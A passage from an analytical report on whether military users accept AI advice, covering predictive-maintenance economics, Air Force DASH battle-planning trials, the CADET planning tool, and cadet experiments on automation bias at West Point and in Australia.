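A unit may still refuse the recommendation if it pays $20,000 for the new part but only $40,000 of the cost of a failure, because a depot, a recovery team or another budget covers the rest. When a part has a 25% chance of failure, the unit expects to pay $10,000 if it waits and $20,000 if it replaces the part. Replacement saves the unit money only when the chance of failure exceeds 50%. The unit's commander can therefore believe the forecast completely and still reject the recommendation, and each rejection would cost the service $30,000 on average.

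The benefits are also hard to see, because the unit's accounts show the 100 parts it bought but not the 25 failures it avoided. If maintainers ignore the forecasts, they can point to 75 parts that kept working. A depot could inspect the removed parts for wear, but it would need to know why each one had been sent. In 2022 the DOD Inspector General found no universal supply code for parts removed because of a forecast. The Pentagon agreed to create one and expected to finish by December of that year.

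Whether to replace a part before it fails also depends on how many spares are available. If a squadron uses its only spare to replace a part that has a 25% chance of failing, it may have to ground another aircraft whose part has already failed. A maintenance officer who rejects an algorithm's recommendation to save the spare for the second aircraft may be acting rationally.

### How often the alerts are wrong

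A commander needs to know how often alerts are wrong to judge whether the unit should follow one. Neither the audits nor the published accounts of Army trials give a false-alarm rate from a trial in a working military unit. The accounts typically describe successes. Route Fifty's *AI, analytics drive Army's predictive maintenance* (2019) reported that, two weeks after its launch, software from the company Uptake correctly predicted a failure in a Bradley fighting vehicle. One correct prediction is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many sound parts the software flagged.

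Defense Advancement's *US Army Extends Predictive Maintenance Technology Partnership with Systecon* reports that a prototype built for the Army had a false-positive rate of 3% and classed unfit vehicles as fully fit 1.5% of the time. These results come from the developer's work on the model, not from mechanics using it. They also seem to concern whether a vehicle is fit now, which is easier to determine than whether it will fail next month.

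Even low error rates could produce many false alarms. Suppose software wrongly flags 3% of sound parts and misses 1.5% of those about to fail, and that 20 parts out of 1,000 are about to fail. It will catch nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 29 of the 980 sound ones, so only about 40% of its alerts will be right.

For the $20,000 part, a 40% chance of failure is four times the break-even level, so the unit should replace the part after every alert, even though most of the parts it removes would have lasted. A crew that expects a good system to be right most of the time might stop following one that saves a lot of money. One airline told GAO that more than 95% of its alerts were valid. Mechanics would find that rate easier to accept, but an airline can raise it by issuing alerts only when failure is almost certain, which means missing more failures.

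The US Army's *Sustainment Proactivity* describes a model that estimated each truck's chance of breaking down and issued a warning when the estimate reached a chosen threshold, such as 25%. A lower threshold catches more breakdowns but sends more sound trucks to the workshop. To protect operational security, the researchers tested this trade-off on artificial data covering 120 drives by 30 trucks in three convoys. The test could therefore show how to choose a threshold, but not how well the model would work on real trucks or whether convoy commanders would follow its warnings.

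The services have reported benefits from predictive maintenance. Apache sensors detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the detection may have saved two lives. The Navy estimated that replacing faulty helicopter components early had avoided 29 emergency landings. After the Navy introduced a predictive system for F/A-18 fighters in 2019, episodes of aircrew suffering problems such as lack of oxygen fell by about 80%. But the services generally had no measures designed to separate the effect of predictive maintenance from that of other changes, and Army aviation officials told GAO that they could not demonstrate cause and effect.

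Record-keeping has only partly improved. By January 2026, according to GAO's tracker, the services had carried out nine of its 16 recommendations from 2022. Six of the seven still open concern measuring or monitoring results. The Navy now has a dashboard and annual reporting for its own programmes. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had not yet satisfied GAO on either measures or monitoring, and the Army expected its first formal predictive-maintenance programmes only in fiscal year 2027. Without such measures, a commander who hesitates to follow the forecasts has little evidence for judging them.

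### Supply software in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has since extended its AI software from individual parts to larger supply questions. In September 2026 its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon was finding more uses for the Maven Smart System, best known as a targeting tool, in logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the war with Iran had shown a need to plan operations using a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. A commander could use it to see whether a plan for next week would leave too few missiles for next month.

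Stanley said that Maven had already replaced six to ten older data systems, but did not say how many of its logistics functions make recommendations or how often logistics staff followed them. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* describes the logistics uses as still being explored. They include a global view of supply chains and a way to test scenarios, which would make Maven as much a planning tool like DART as a source of orders.

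Generative AI is widely available too. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Stanley described pilot programmes that use generative AI to draft contracts. There is little public evidence that it chooses what to send to units in the field. The artillery resupply system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe is still a proposal.

Monument is an AI tool that works out which shortages do most to keep weapons out of service. Planners can use it to tell how much readiness would improve if they bought particular parts, according to the Pentagon official Patrick Kelleher in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026). The department is developing a separate AI tool to find suppliers. Officials discuss the resulting options with the services and programme managers, so the output is partly an argument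 for budget negotiations. Kelleher hopes that the numbers will help maintenance compete for money. But fitting the parts also requires mechanics, and he said that the workforce was too small for the work already planned.

War makes this advice harder to assess. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested machine learning as a way to choose which spare parts an A-10C attack aircraft unit should take to last 30 days. On historical data, the AI predicted part failures better than the Air Force's existing method and was much more cost-effective, though updating the existing method with data brought it close to the AI's performance. Zhang and colleagues warn that peacetime records may not predict wartime needs and that AI can't estimate very rare failures, which may become more common in combat. A squadron that learned to trust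 the forecasts in peacetime might therefore trust them too much early in a war.

The danger is greatest when an enemy is attacking the supply lines. GAO (2026) reported that the Pentagon has difficulty supplying its forces, especially in contested environments. There, the right route or delivery time depends on what the enemy can see and hit, so resupply involves many of the same uncertainties as tactics. A breakdown that costs $200,000 in peacetime could strand a convoy under fire, so it may be worth leaving a truck behind even when its chance of failure is well below 10%. But each truck left behind also means less ammunition for troops who may die without it, so the price of the part has little bearing on the decision.

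### Is logistics advice easier to accept?

No study appears to have directly tested the common assumption that commanders accept advice about logistics more readily than advice about tactics. A fair test would give the same officers logistical and tactical recommendations that were equally likely to be right and had similar consequences if wrong, then record which ones they followed. Some of the recommendations would have to come from human staff, to test for algorithm aversion.

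The three American cases only partly support the assumption. Planners adopted DART and Jigsaw quickly, but those tools took over slow work and left most of the choices to the planners. Predictive maintenance is no more lethal than tanker planning, yet after two decades maintainers still did not regularly follow its forecasts. Following them often meant extra work for a mechanic on a part that seemed fine, and the benefits went largely to someone else. All three tasks belong to logistics, so these differences between them explain the contrast better than the category does.

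The evidence is also somewhat biased. The developers of DART and Jigsaw had good reason to publicise their success, while a planning tool that nobody used would probably get no publicity. Auditors examined predictive maintenance because Congress and the Pentagon wanted to know why progress was slow. A broader sample of logistics software might include more failures like the first demonstration on the USS Mason.

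## Air combat planning: the US Air Force's tests of machine-made options

A flawed plan for an air strike can get the aircrew killed, whereas a wrong maintenance forecast usually wastes a part. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that helps plan air strikes, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The users are air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation and prepare options for a commander.

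### How the tests worked

The Air Force held three two-week experiments in 2025 at an unclassified centre in Las Vegas. Keeping secret data out made it easier for companies and allies to take part. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for the first experiment, and six companies and a military team built them for each of the other two. Canadians worked with the Americans in the first and third experiments, and British personnel joined them in the third.

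Each experiment covered one step in planning:

- DASH 1, in April, was about which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in a given case, from attack to rescue or resupply.
- DASH 2, in July, was about which available weapon system would best destroy a given target.
- DASH 3, in September, was about whole courses of action. Crews had to plan an air strike, for example, or protect a disabled Navy ship that was adrift.

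*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how crews in DASH 1 first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software produced three times as many valid answers as the humans alone. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

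The crews worked unaided first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force could have ruled this out by having half the crews start with the software. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could easily affect a comparison of errors. If the error rate stayed the same while the number of valid answers tripled, someone would have to catch about three times as many wrong answers.

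Air Force researchers collected data on the crews' performance and workload. But in its public accounts, the Air Force does not say who graded the plans, what made a plan valid, or whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

### More options than a crew can check

According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software in DASH 2 made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working without it. In one hour, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

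Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave smaller numbers. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he recalled software taking roughly eight seconds to generate ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to generate three. At that pace, a crew would produce about 11 options an hour. Thirty times that is about 340, far short of 6,000. The two most prolific tools may have been unusual, or the figures may come from different parts of the test.

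General Claude was also more cautious about the quality of the machine's plans, saying "they weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct. General Claude blamed the flaws on the two-week programming limit and expected later versions to do better, but said a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

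The official account described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. This does not contradict General Claude, because the crews' own plans may have been wrong just as often, but the account does not give a human accuracy rate for DASH 2. In one case it mentions, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 options would have been invalid.

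The two most prolific tools each produced roughly 300 options per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review one tool's options, about three times as long as the crew needed to make three plans of its own. Ten seconds is also very little time to compare a weapon's sensor with the weather forecast.

| What the officer checks | Time on each option | Total checking time |
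|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 options for 20 problems | 10 seconds | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| All 300 options for one problem | 10 seconds | 50 minutes |
| A shortlist of ten | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

An officer who needs only one valid plan does not have to check every option. If 70% are valid and the officer can recognise a valid one, checking them in random order will usually turn one up on the first or second try. The full list matters only to someone who wants the best plan, or spare plans in case the situation changes.

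Reviewing even a shortlist takes up most of the time saved. Breaking Defense calculated from General Claude's figures that the software generated options 400 times faster than the humans. If an officer then spends a minute on each of the ten options, the whole job takes just over ten minutes instead of 16, which makes it only about 1.6 times faster.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the later experiments, distinguished two roles for humans. A human in the loop helps create the options, while a human on the loop only makes some final decisions after the computer has made and ranked all the recommendations. The second arrangement needs far less checking, but an officer who approves the top option also accepts the computer's ranking of hundreds of plans that nobody has read.

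### The best machine and the typical crew

Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best system's plans in DASH 3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The crews typically took around 19 minutes, while AI systems could generate plans in under a minute.

The first figure is for the best of several tools, while the second is for human performance in general. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, but the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. Even when all members of a group are equally good, luck raises the top score above the average. If seven crews each made 30 plans, and every plan had a 48% chance of being viable, the best crew would typically score about 60%. That is still far below 97%, so the best tool very probably did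 outperform the crews under these conditions.

The test conditions favored the software, however. Colonel Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the Air Force deliberately took the crews outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems involving ships, cyber operations and electronic warfare. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training. Crews and software both received about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the crews often forgot or misremembered the details.

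Keeping track of 20 pages is an advantage in a war, when crews will also face unfamiliar problems. But the crews in the test were working with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The company with the best tool had also adjusted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's 97% result therefore depended partly on human preparation that a headquarters under attack might not have time to repeat.

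Operators added the effects of bad weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. That may have made DASH 3 a weak test of the kind of error General Claude had described. Colonel Ohlund said the team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but a plan can fail even if it contains no invented facts.

The Air Force has not reported how many of the software's unviable plans the crews approved, or how many viable ones they rejected. Suppose an officer rejects 70% of unviable plans, but also 10% of viable ones. The table shows what this officer would do with 100 plans from the best tool in DASH 3, and with 100 from a tool whose plans are viable 70% of the time.

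| Viable plans out of 100 | Viable plans rejected | Unviable plans rejected | Unviable share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | About 10 | About 2 | 1% |
| 70 | 7 | 21 | 12.5% |

With the better tool, more than four in five of the officer's refusals are mistakes, and an observer might attribute them to algorithm aversion. But the officer checks the worse tool's plans in the same way, and three in four of those refusals are correct. Mistaken refusals do little harm if the software can supply another plan in seconds. Checking is worthwhile even with the better tool if it stops two bad strikes in every hundred.

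The combat was simulated, so approving a bad plan put no lives at risk. None of the tools was ready for operational use, unlike the Maven software that American forces already have. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. The published results don't include a commander's choice. Battle managers often lack the authority to order what they plan, and Colonel Ohlund compared their job to that of a staff officer who packages options for a general.

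### CADET and the judges who did not know

The US Army graded machine-made plans more carefully in the early 2000s. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe a tool called CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which filled in the details of a commander's plan. It worked as follows:

1. A planner entered the commander's concept, typically as 2 to 20 broad tasks, such as an attack by one task force along a given route.
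2. CADET broke these down into as many as 500 smaller actions. It assigned units, chose routes and estimated casualties and supplies.
3. For some actions it predicted an enemy reaction and planned a response. If one unit had to pass through another's lines, for example, CADET could expect enemy artillery fire and prepare to fire back.
4. About 20 seconds later, the planner saw the result as a large table with time periods across the top and types of activity, such as movement or logistics, down the side.
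5. The planner edited the table or changed the original concept and ran CADET again.

CADET highlighted the parts of a plan that broke its rules but left them in place. Kott and colleagues had noticed that officers often knew a way around such a problem, or were willing to take the risk. The highlighting gave officers something specific to accept or reject.

Some experienced planners doubted that such a tool could work. They called tactical planning more art than science, or expected a computer's plans to be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. In response, Kott and colleagues ran an experiment using five brigade attacks from Army exercises and the tables that human staffs had written for them. They had CADET plan the same attacks, and a retired officer then edited its tables, changing or deleting no more than 2–3% of the entries.

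To keep the judges from favouring or marking down a plan because a computer seemed to have made it, the researchers prepared each plan in two styles:

| | Human-looking version | Machine-looking version |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff's plan | Original style kept | Spelling, terms and abbreviations tidied |
| CADET's plan after editing | Spelling errors and inconsistent terms added | Original style kept |

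Nine judges, all Army or Marine majors, lieutenant colonels or colonels, graded the plans. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that the judges used a scale of 0 to 10 and gave both kinds of plan essentially the same grades. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

A CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with roughly 16 for a human staff. The staff figure is an estimate based on similar exercises, because Kott and colleagues had no records of the original planning sessions. The CADET figure leaves out the time needed to enter the commander's concept, but even if that took an hour, CADET would have saved more than 14 person-hours per plan.

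With only nine judges and five scenarios, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the plans were equally good. The tool's developers also ran the test, and nobody carried out the plans. The grades couldn't settle whether CADET was too predictable, since an enemy would learn its patterns by seeing many of its plans. Still, the judging was better than anything the Air Force has described for DASH, where graders who knew a plan's origin could have favoured the software or been too hard on it.

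Blind grading measures a plan's quality but hides whether a person or a computer made it, and algorithm aversion depends on knowing that. Commanders normally know whether a plan came from their staff or from a computer. To test whether that knowledge matters, researchers could give two groups of officers the same plan, telling one group that a staff wrote it and the other that software did. Any difference in adoption rates would come from the label or from chance. The CADET result would make it harder to justify refusing a computer-made plan on grounds of quality, but it does not show how many officers would refuse one.

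Kott and colleagues also observed people who knew they were using CADET. Users could expand a plan about ten tasks at a time and inspect each stage, but they typically did this only a few times. Once familiar with the tool and confident in its conclusions, they let it produce the whole plan at once. This is better evidence of acceptance than the grades because it is observed behaviour, though the developers give no numbers. It may also be an early sign that people were ceasing to check a machine that is usually right.

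Users also had some trouble understanding the finished plan, even though CADET laid it out in the kind of table that officers normally used. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but less well for explaining someone else's. CADET's tables were also unusually detailed. Unlike a staff that has spent hours making its own plan, an officer who receives 500 actions from a computer has to work out why each unit is where it is before judging them.

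### Operators who changed their minds

Henley writes that scepticism was common at the start of DASH 3 and that trust rose steadily as operators used the tools. The evidence comes mainly from one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first but came to see the software as a good starting point. Nguyen described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust.

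Henley works in the public affairs office of the Air Force wing that includes the squadron hosting the tests. A press release would be unlikely to feature an officer who had decided the tools were useless. The Air Force has not published trust ratings from before and after the experiment, so outsiders can't tell how many operators changed their minds or by how much. The same press office called the evidence on confidence in DASH 1 "anecdotal".

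Even so, Nguyen's remark describes a form of acceptance that researchers can easily miss if they count only approvals and refusals. An officer who treats a plan as 80% finished intends to change it, which is a sensible way to use software that makes subtle mistakes. The trust may also have come partly from operators giving feedback directly to the programmers during these experiments, which crews who receive a finished product will not be able to do.

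A German experiment suggests that better results do not automatically bring more confidence. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly gave some of 30 participants an AI tool for searching and summarising 50 news articles about a poison gas attack in Syria. Under time pressure, participants with the tool made better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. However, they were no more confident in their sources than participants without it. Confidence in news articles differs from trust in software, but the result shows why researchers should measure performance and confidence separately.

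People in real aircraft may also react differently from people in an office in Las Vegas. The War Zone mentions earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, convinced it would put him in danger.

### The 2026 rounds and the plan to build trust

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three planning steps in an experiment called MASH. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that members of the Space Force joined the crews and that participants served as expert evaluators, looking for limitations in the software's decisions. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 to 60 minutes for one task, and that with the tool it could now complete five or six. By then the team also had a week's practice, and the programmers had been changing the tools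 in response to feedback.

Errors can also accumulate when a plan depends on several tools. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and nobody catches their mistakes, the final plan will be right about 73% of the time. With 13 steps that are each 97% reliable, the figure is about 67%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the plan. They suggest that crews should check the results between steps, which would use up some of the time saved.

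The Air Force has not released a viability rate for MASH. Colonel Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way and that early trends again showed faster decisions.

Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that showed crews and companies the results of each trial as soon as it ended. Such feedback could help crews learn when to rely on a tool, if it covers mistakes as well as speed. The Air Force again published no viability rate. Colonel Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are more like a commander's decisions but make it harder to define a viable plan. The Air Force also wants to move successful tools to classified networks, where crews would have the data they know.

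Air Force officials have proposed several ways to build airmen's trust. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the service's command-and-control programmes, favours limited uses of AI. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess software if the task is narrow enough for them to know roughly what the result should look like. His argument applies to the weapon-matching errors in DASH 2, which an experienced officer could spot. It applies less to DASH 3, because the problems were unfamiliar and crews were least able to judge the software when they most needed it.

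Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, told a conference that the service should build trust through leadership, culture and risk management instead of relying only on technical transparency, MeriTalk reported. His reason was that AI systems are becoming more powerful but harder to explain. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. There is some urgency because experts warn of fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight, as Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’*.

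Comfort is a poor target, though, because an officer can become comfortable with a plan that won't work, such as one that uses an infrared weapon under thick cloud. The Air Force could instead mix unviable plans with good ones during training and record how many of each the crews approve. If crews approved more good plans over time without approving more bad ones, the Air Force would have evidence that their trust was justified.

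## Officer cadets given right and wrong advice: West Point and Australia

The Air Force has not said how many of the software's bad plans its crews approved. Researchers can measure how often people accept bad advice if they decide beforehand which advice will be wrong, and two teams have done this with officer cadets. In August and September 2024, an Australian team asked 81 trainee officers whether to shoot people in video clips, some of which carried AI labels. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, advice on identifying aircraft.

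### One round at West Point

The cadets first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, and found out after each whether they had been right. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and five harder.

In a real round, the cadet saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it as friendly or enemy. The cadet then read the opinion of an adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, who was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing. After a reminder of the first answer, the cadet gave a final one. In about one round in nine, the cadet got no advice and the first answer stood.

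A computer randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct, so the advice was right only about half the time.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn describe the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

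Answering before seeing the advice probably made people harder to mislead. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge classroom problems before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Judging first lowered the odds of completely copying a misleading recommendation by about 60%, but made no significant difference when the recommendation was good. Commanders using software that drafts orders or ranks targets see its answer first, so the West Point results may understate how often people follow wrong advice from such software.

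### What a claim of testing does

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) as when they read that the adviser was still in testing (4.6%). They changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). The young members of the public changed their answers more often overall, but at almost the same rate for a well-tested adviser (11.7%) as for one still in testing (11.4%).

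These percentages are less certain than the comparisons between them. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in the text, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Cadets switch less than the public in both sets of figures.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system is sensible, but calibrated trust depends on how reliable the system is, and the cadets had only a sentence about testing to go on. The advisers described as "extensively tested" were wrong as often as the others, so cadets gained nothing by trusting them more. A company could write the same sentence about a poor product. Before relying on such a claim, a commander would want to know how often the system was wrong in testing and whether the tests resembled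 the situation at hand.

Civilian research also suggests that people pay attention to a system's record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites experiments in which participants relied more on advice after reading, or seeing for themselves, that its source was accurate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust much more than the confidence score attached to each prediction. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) blurred this distinction by reporting that cadets looked at the tool's confidence indicators. The cadets actually read a description of past testing, which did not include the adviser's confidence about any particular aircraft.

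In the full nine-country sample, a claim of extensive testing raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that the effect depended on who was reading:

- People with a perfect practice score changed their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. People who had got every practice round wrong switched at about the same rate for both.
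- People whose general trust in AI was above the median were substantially more likely to follow a well-tested AI. The description made less difference to people with lower trust.

Evidence of testing may therefore be least persuasive to the officers who distrust AI most, at least if they receive it as a one-sentence assurance.

The practice scores may also explain why the cadets noticed the description when the young public did not. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Many members of the public probably did not understand the task or were not trying very hard, so they may also have skimmed the sentence about testing.

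### The right denominator for wrong advice

The paper's main finding is that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592) for the public. Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a key feature was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice by looking.

The 516 trials seem to include right advice as well as wrong. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice:

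236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

That is very close to 516. Since the advice was right about half the time, only about 258 of the trials gave a cadet any wrong advice to follow. The same reasoning gives about 796 for the public. The error rates are then:

cadets: 20 ÷ 258 ≈ 8%

public: 143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18%

The paper's own regression supports this correction. It uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. It estimates that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets' rate is still less than half the public's, but both rates are about twice the headline figures.

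The denominator is a bigger problem for what the paper calls algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials (229 trials) and the public in 45.1%. If only about 258 of the cadets' trials had right advice, they would have rejected almost nine-tenths of it.

This result comes from the paper's definition of following advice, which requires a participant to switch to the recommended answer. If a cadet correctly calls an aircraft friendly, gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it, the trial counts as a rejection of right advice. For all 229 to be real refusals, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in nearly all of those 258 trials. They scored 77% in practice, so they can't have been wrong that often.

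A rough estimate is possible if people were as accurate in the easier rounds as they had been in practice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials with right AI advice** | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, changed to the right one | 29 | 78 |
| First answer wrong, kept | 30 | 304 |
| **Trials with wrong AI advice** | 258 | 796 |
| First answer right, changed to the wrong one | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |

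On this estimate, the 229 "rejections" consist of 199 cases of agreement and only 30 refusals. Cadets who had made a mistake accepted the correction about half the time, compared with about a fifth for members of the public. The cadets may therefore have done better than the public, even though the figures of 44% and 45% are nearly identical.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of first answers. If cadets were right at first in 85% of the easier rounds, they refused only about a quarter of the corrections, but if they were right in 70%, they refused more than 60%. For the public, the practice score probably understates first-answer accuracy, since it implies that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. If their accuracy was 65%, they followed about 28% of the advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect from people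 who couldn't tell the difference.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to follow right advice. The data do not support this conclusion, because it rests on the 44% figure. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from cadets' confidence in their own first answers, but agreement with the advice is a larger problem for the measure than either.

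The experiment also has a better test of algorithm aversion, because some cadets got the same kind of advice from a human analyst. Cadets changed their minds about as often for the AI as for the analyst, so there is no sign that they rejected advice because it came from an algorithm. They were reluctant to change their minds in either case, which served them well because the advice was right only half the time and they could see the aircraft for themselves.

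Cadets also had no chance to revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their minds unprompted. Some of the 20 errors may have been second thoughts that happened to match the advice.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. Defense One went further in its headline, claiming that cadets "can be trained". The experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and the cadets differed from the comparison group in many ways besides education and exposure to AI.

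All the cadets attended one American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries. More of the cadets were male (72%, compared with 43% of the public), and more had studied science or engineering (59%, compared with 36%). The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the cadets had three more years to see AI make mistakes. The course director invited 529 cadets to take the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Fewer than half completed it, and those who did may have been more diligent than their classmates.

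Ability at the task could also matter. Someone who can see that an aircraft has enemy wing tips has a reason to ignore an AI that calls it friendly. The gap remains clear after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of ability, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of ability.

The regression also gives evidence against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. The cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 compared with 0.25), but after controlling for group, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The effect of knowledge may not be linear, however. Across the nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for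 those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. But switching includes changing a wrong answer to a right one, so the 25% peak does not by itself show bias.

Stated trust did not predict the errors either. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on trust in AI, at 0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but followed wrong advice less than half as often. The two groups differed more on whether AI was on balance more accurate than humans. Members of the public who thought it was outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried that it was dangerous.

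West Point could test whether training works by teaching half of a year group about automation bias before the experiment and the other half afterwards. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", so the academy would also need to know whether a shorter course worked for soldiers elsewhere.

### Shoot or hold fire in Australia

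In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether soldiers pay attention to AI software. Optimists who expect military AI to save civilians from mistakes assume that they do, as do pessimists who expect soldiers to stop thinking for themselves. The participants were cadets from all three services at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Most were in their third year, and almost half had taken a course in military ethics.

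Each cadet played a gunner covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The gunner controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint. Armed civilians and enemy fighters were active in the area, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone a target. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

The cadet then watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. In half, a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin. In the rest, a stranger carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The cadet could click the mouse to shoot or let the clip run to its end. Shooting was correct if the stranger posed a threat, for example by aiming a rifle at the soldiers, and wrong if the stranger held only a camera or phone.

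Some clips had no labels. Others had labels like those produced by vision AI, software that draws a box around an object and names it. The researchers made these labels themselves and deliberately got some wrong.

Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own judgment of the clips. That explanation makes less sense for the clips that were not easy to judge.

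The published results are coefficients from a statistical model, which convert to approximate percentages. For the clips of the cabin in higher resolution, the model's baseline is 0.84, and a camera lowers it by 1.72:

0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88

chance of a correct decision = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.88) ≈ 29%

The table gives the same calculation for the other clips, averaging over clothing, gender and labels.

| Scene | Object | Correct, higher resolution | Correct, lower resolution |
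|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger leaves cabin | Rifle | 93% | 82% |
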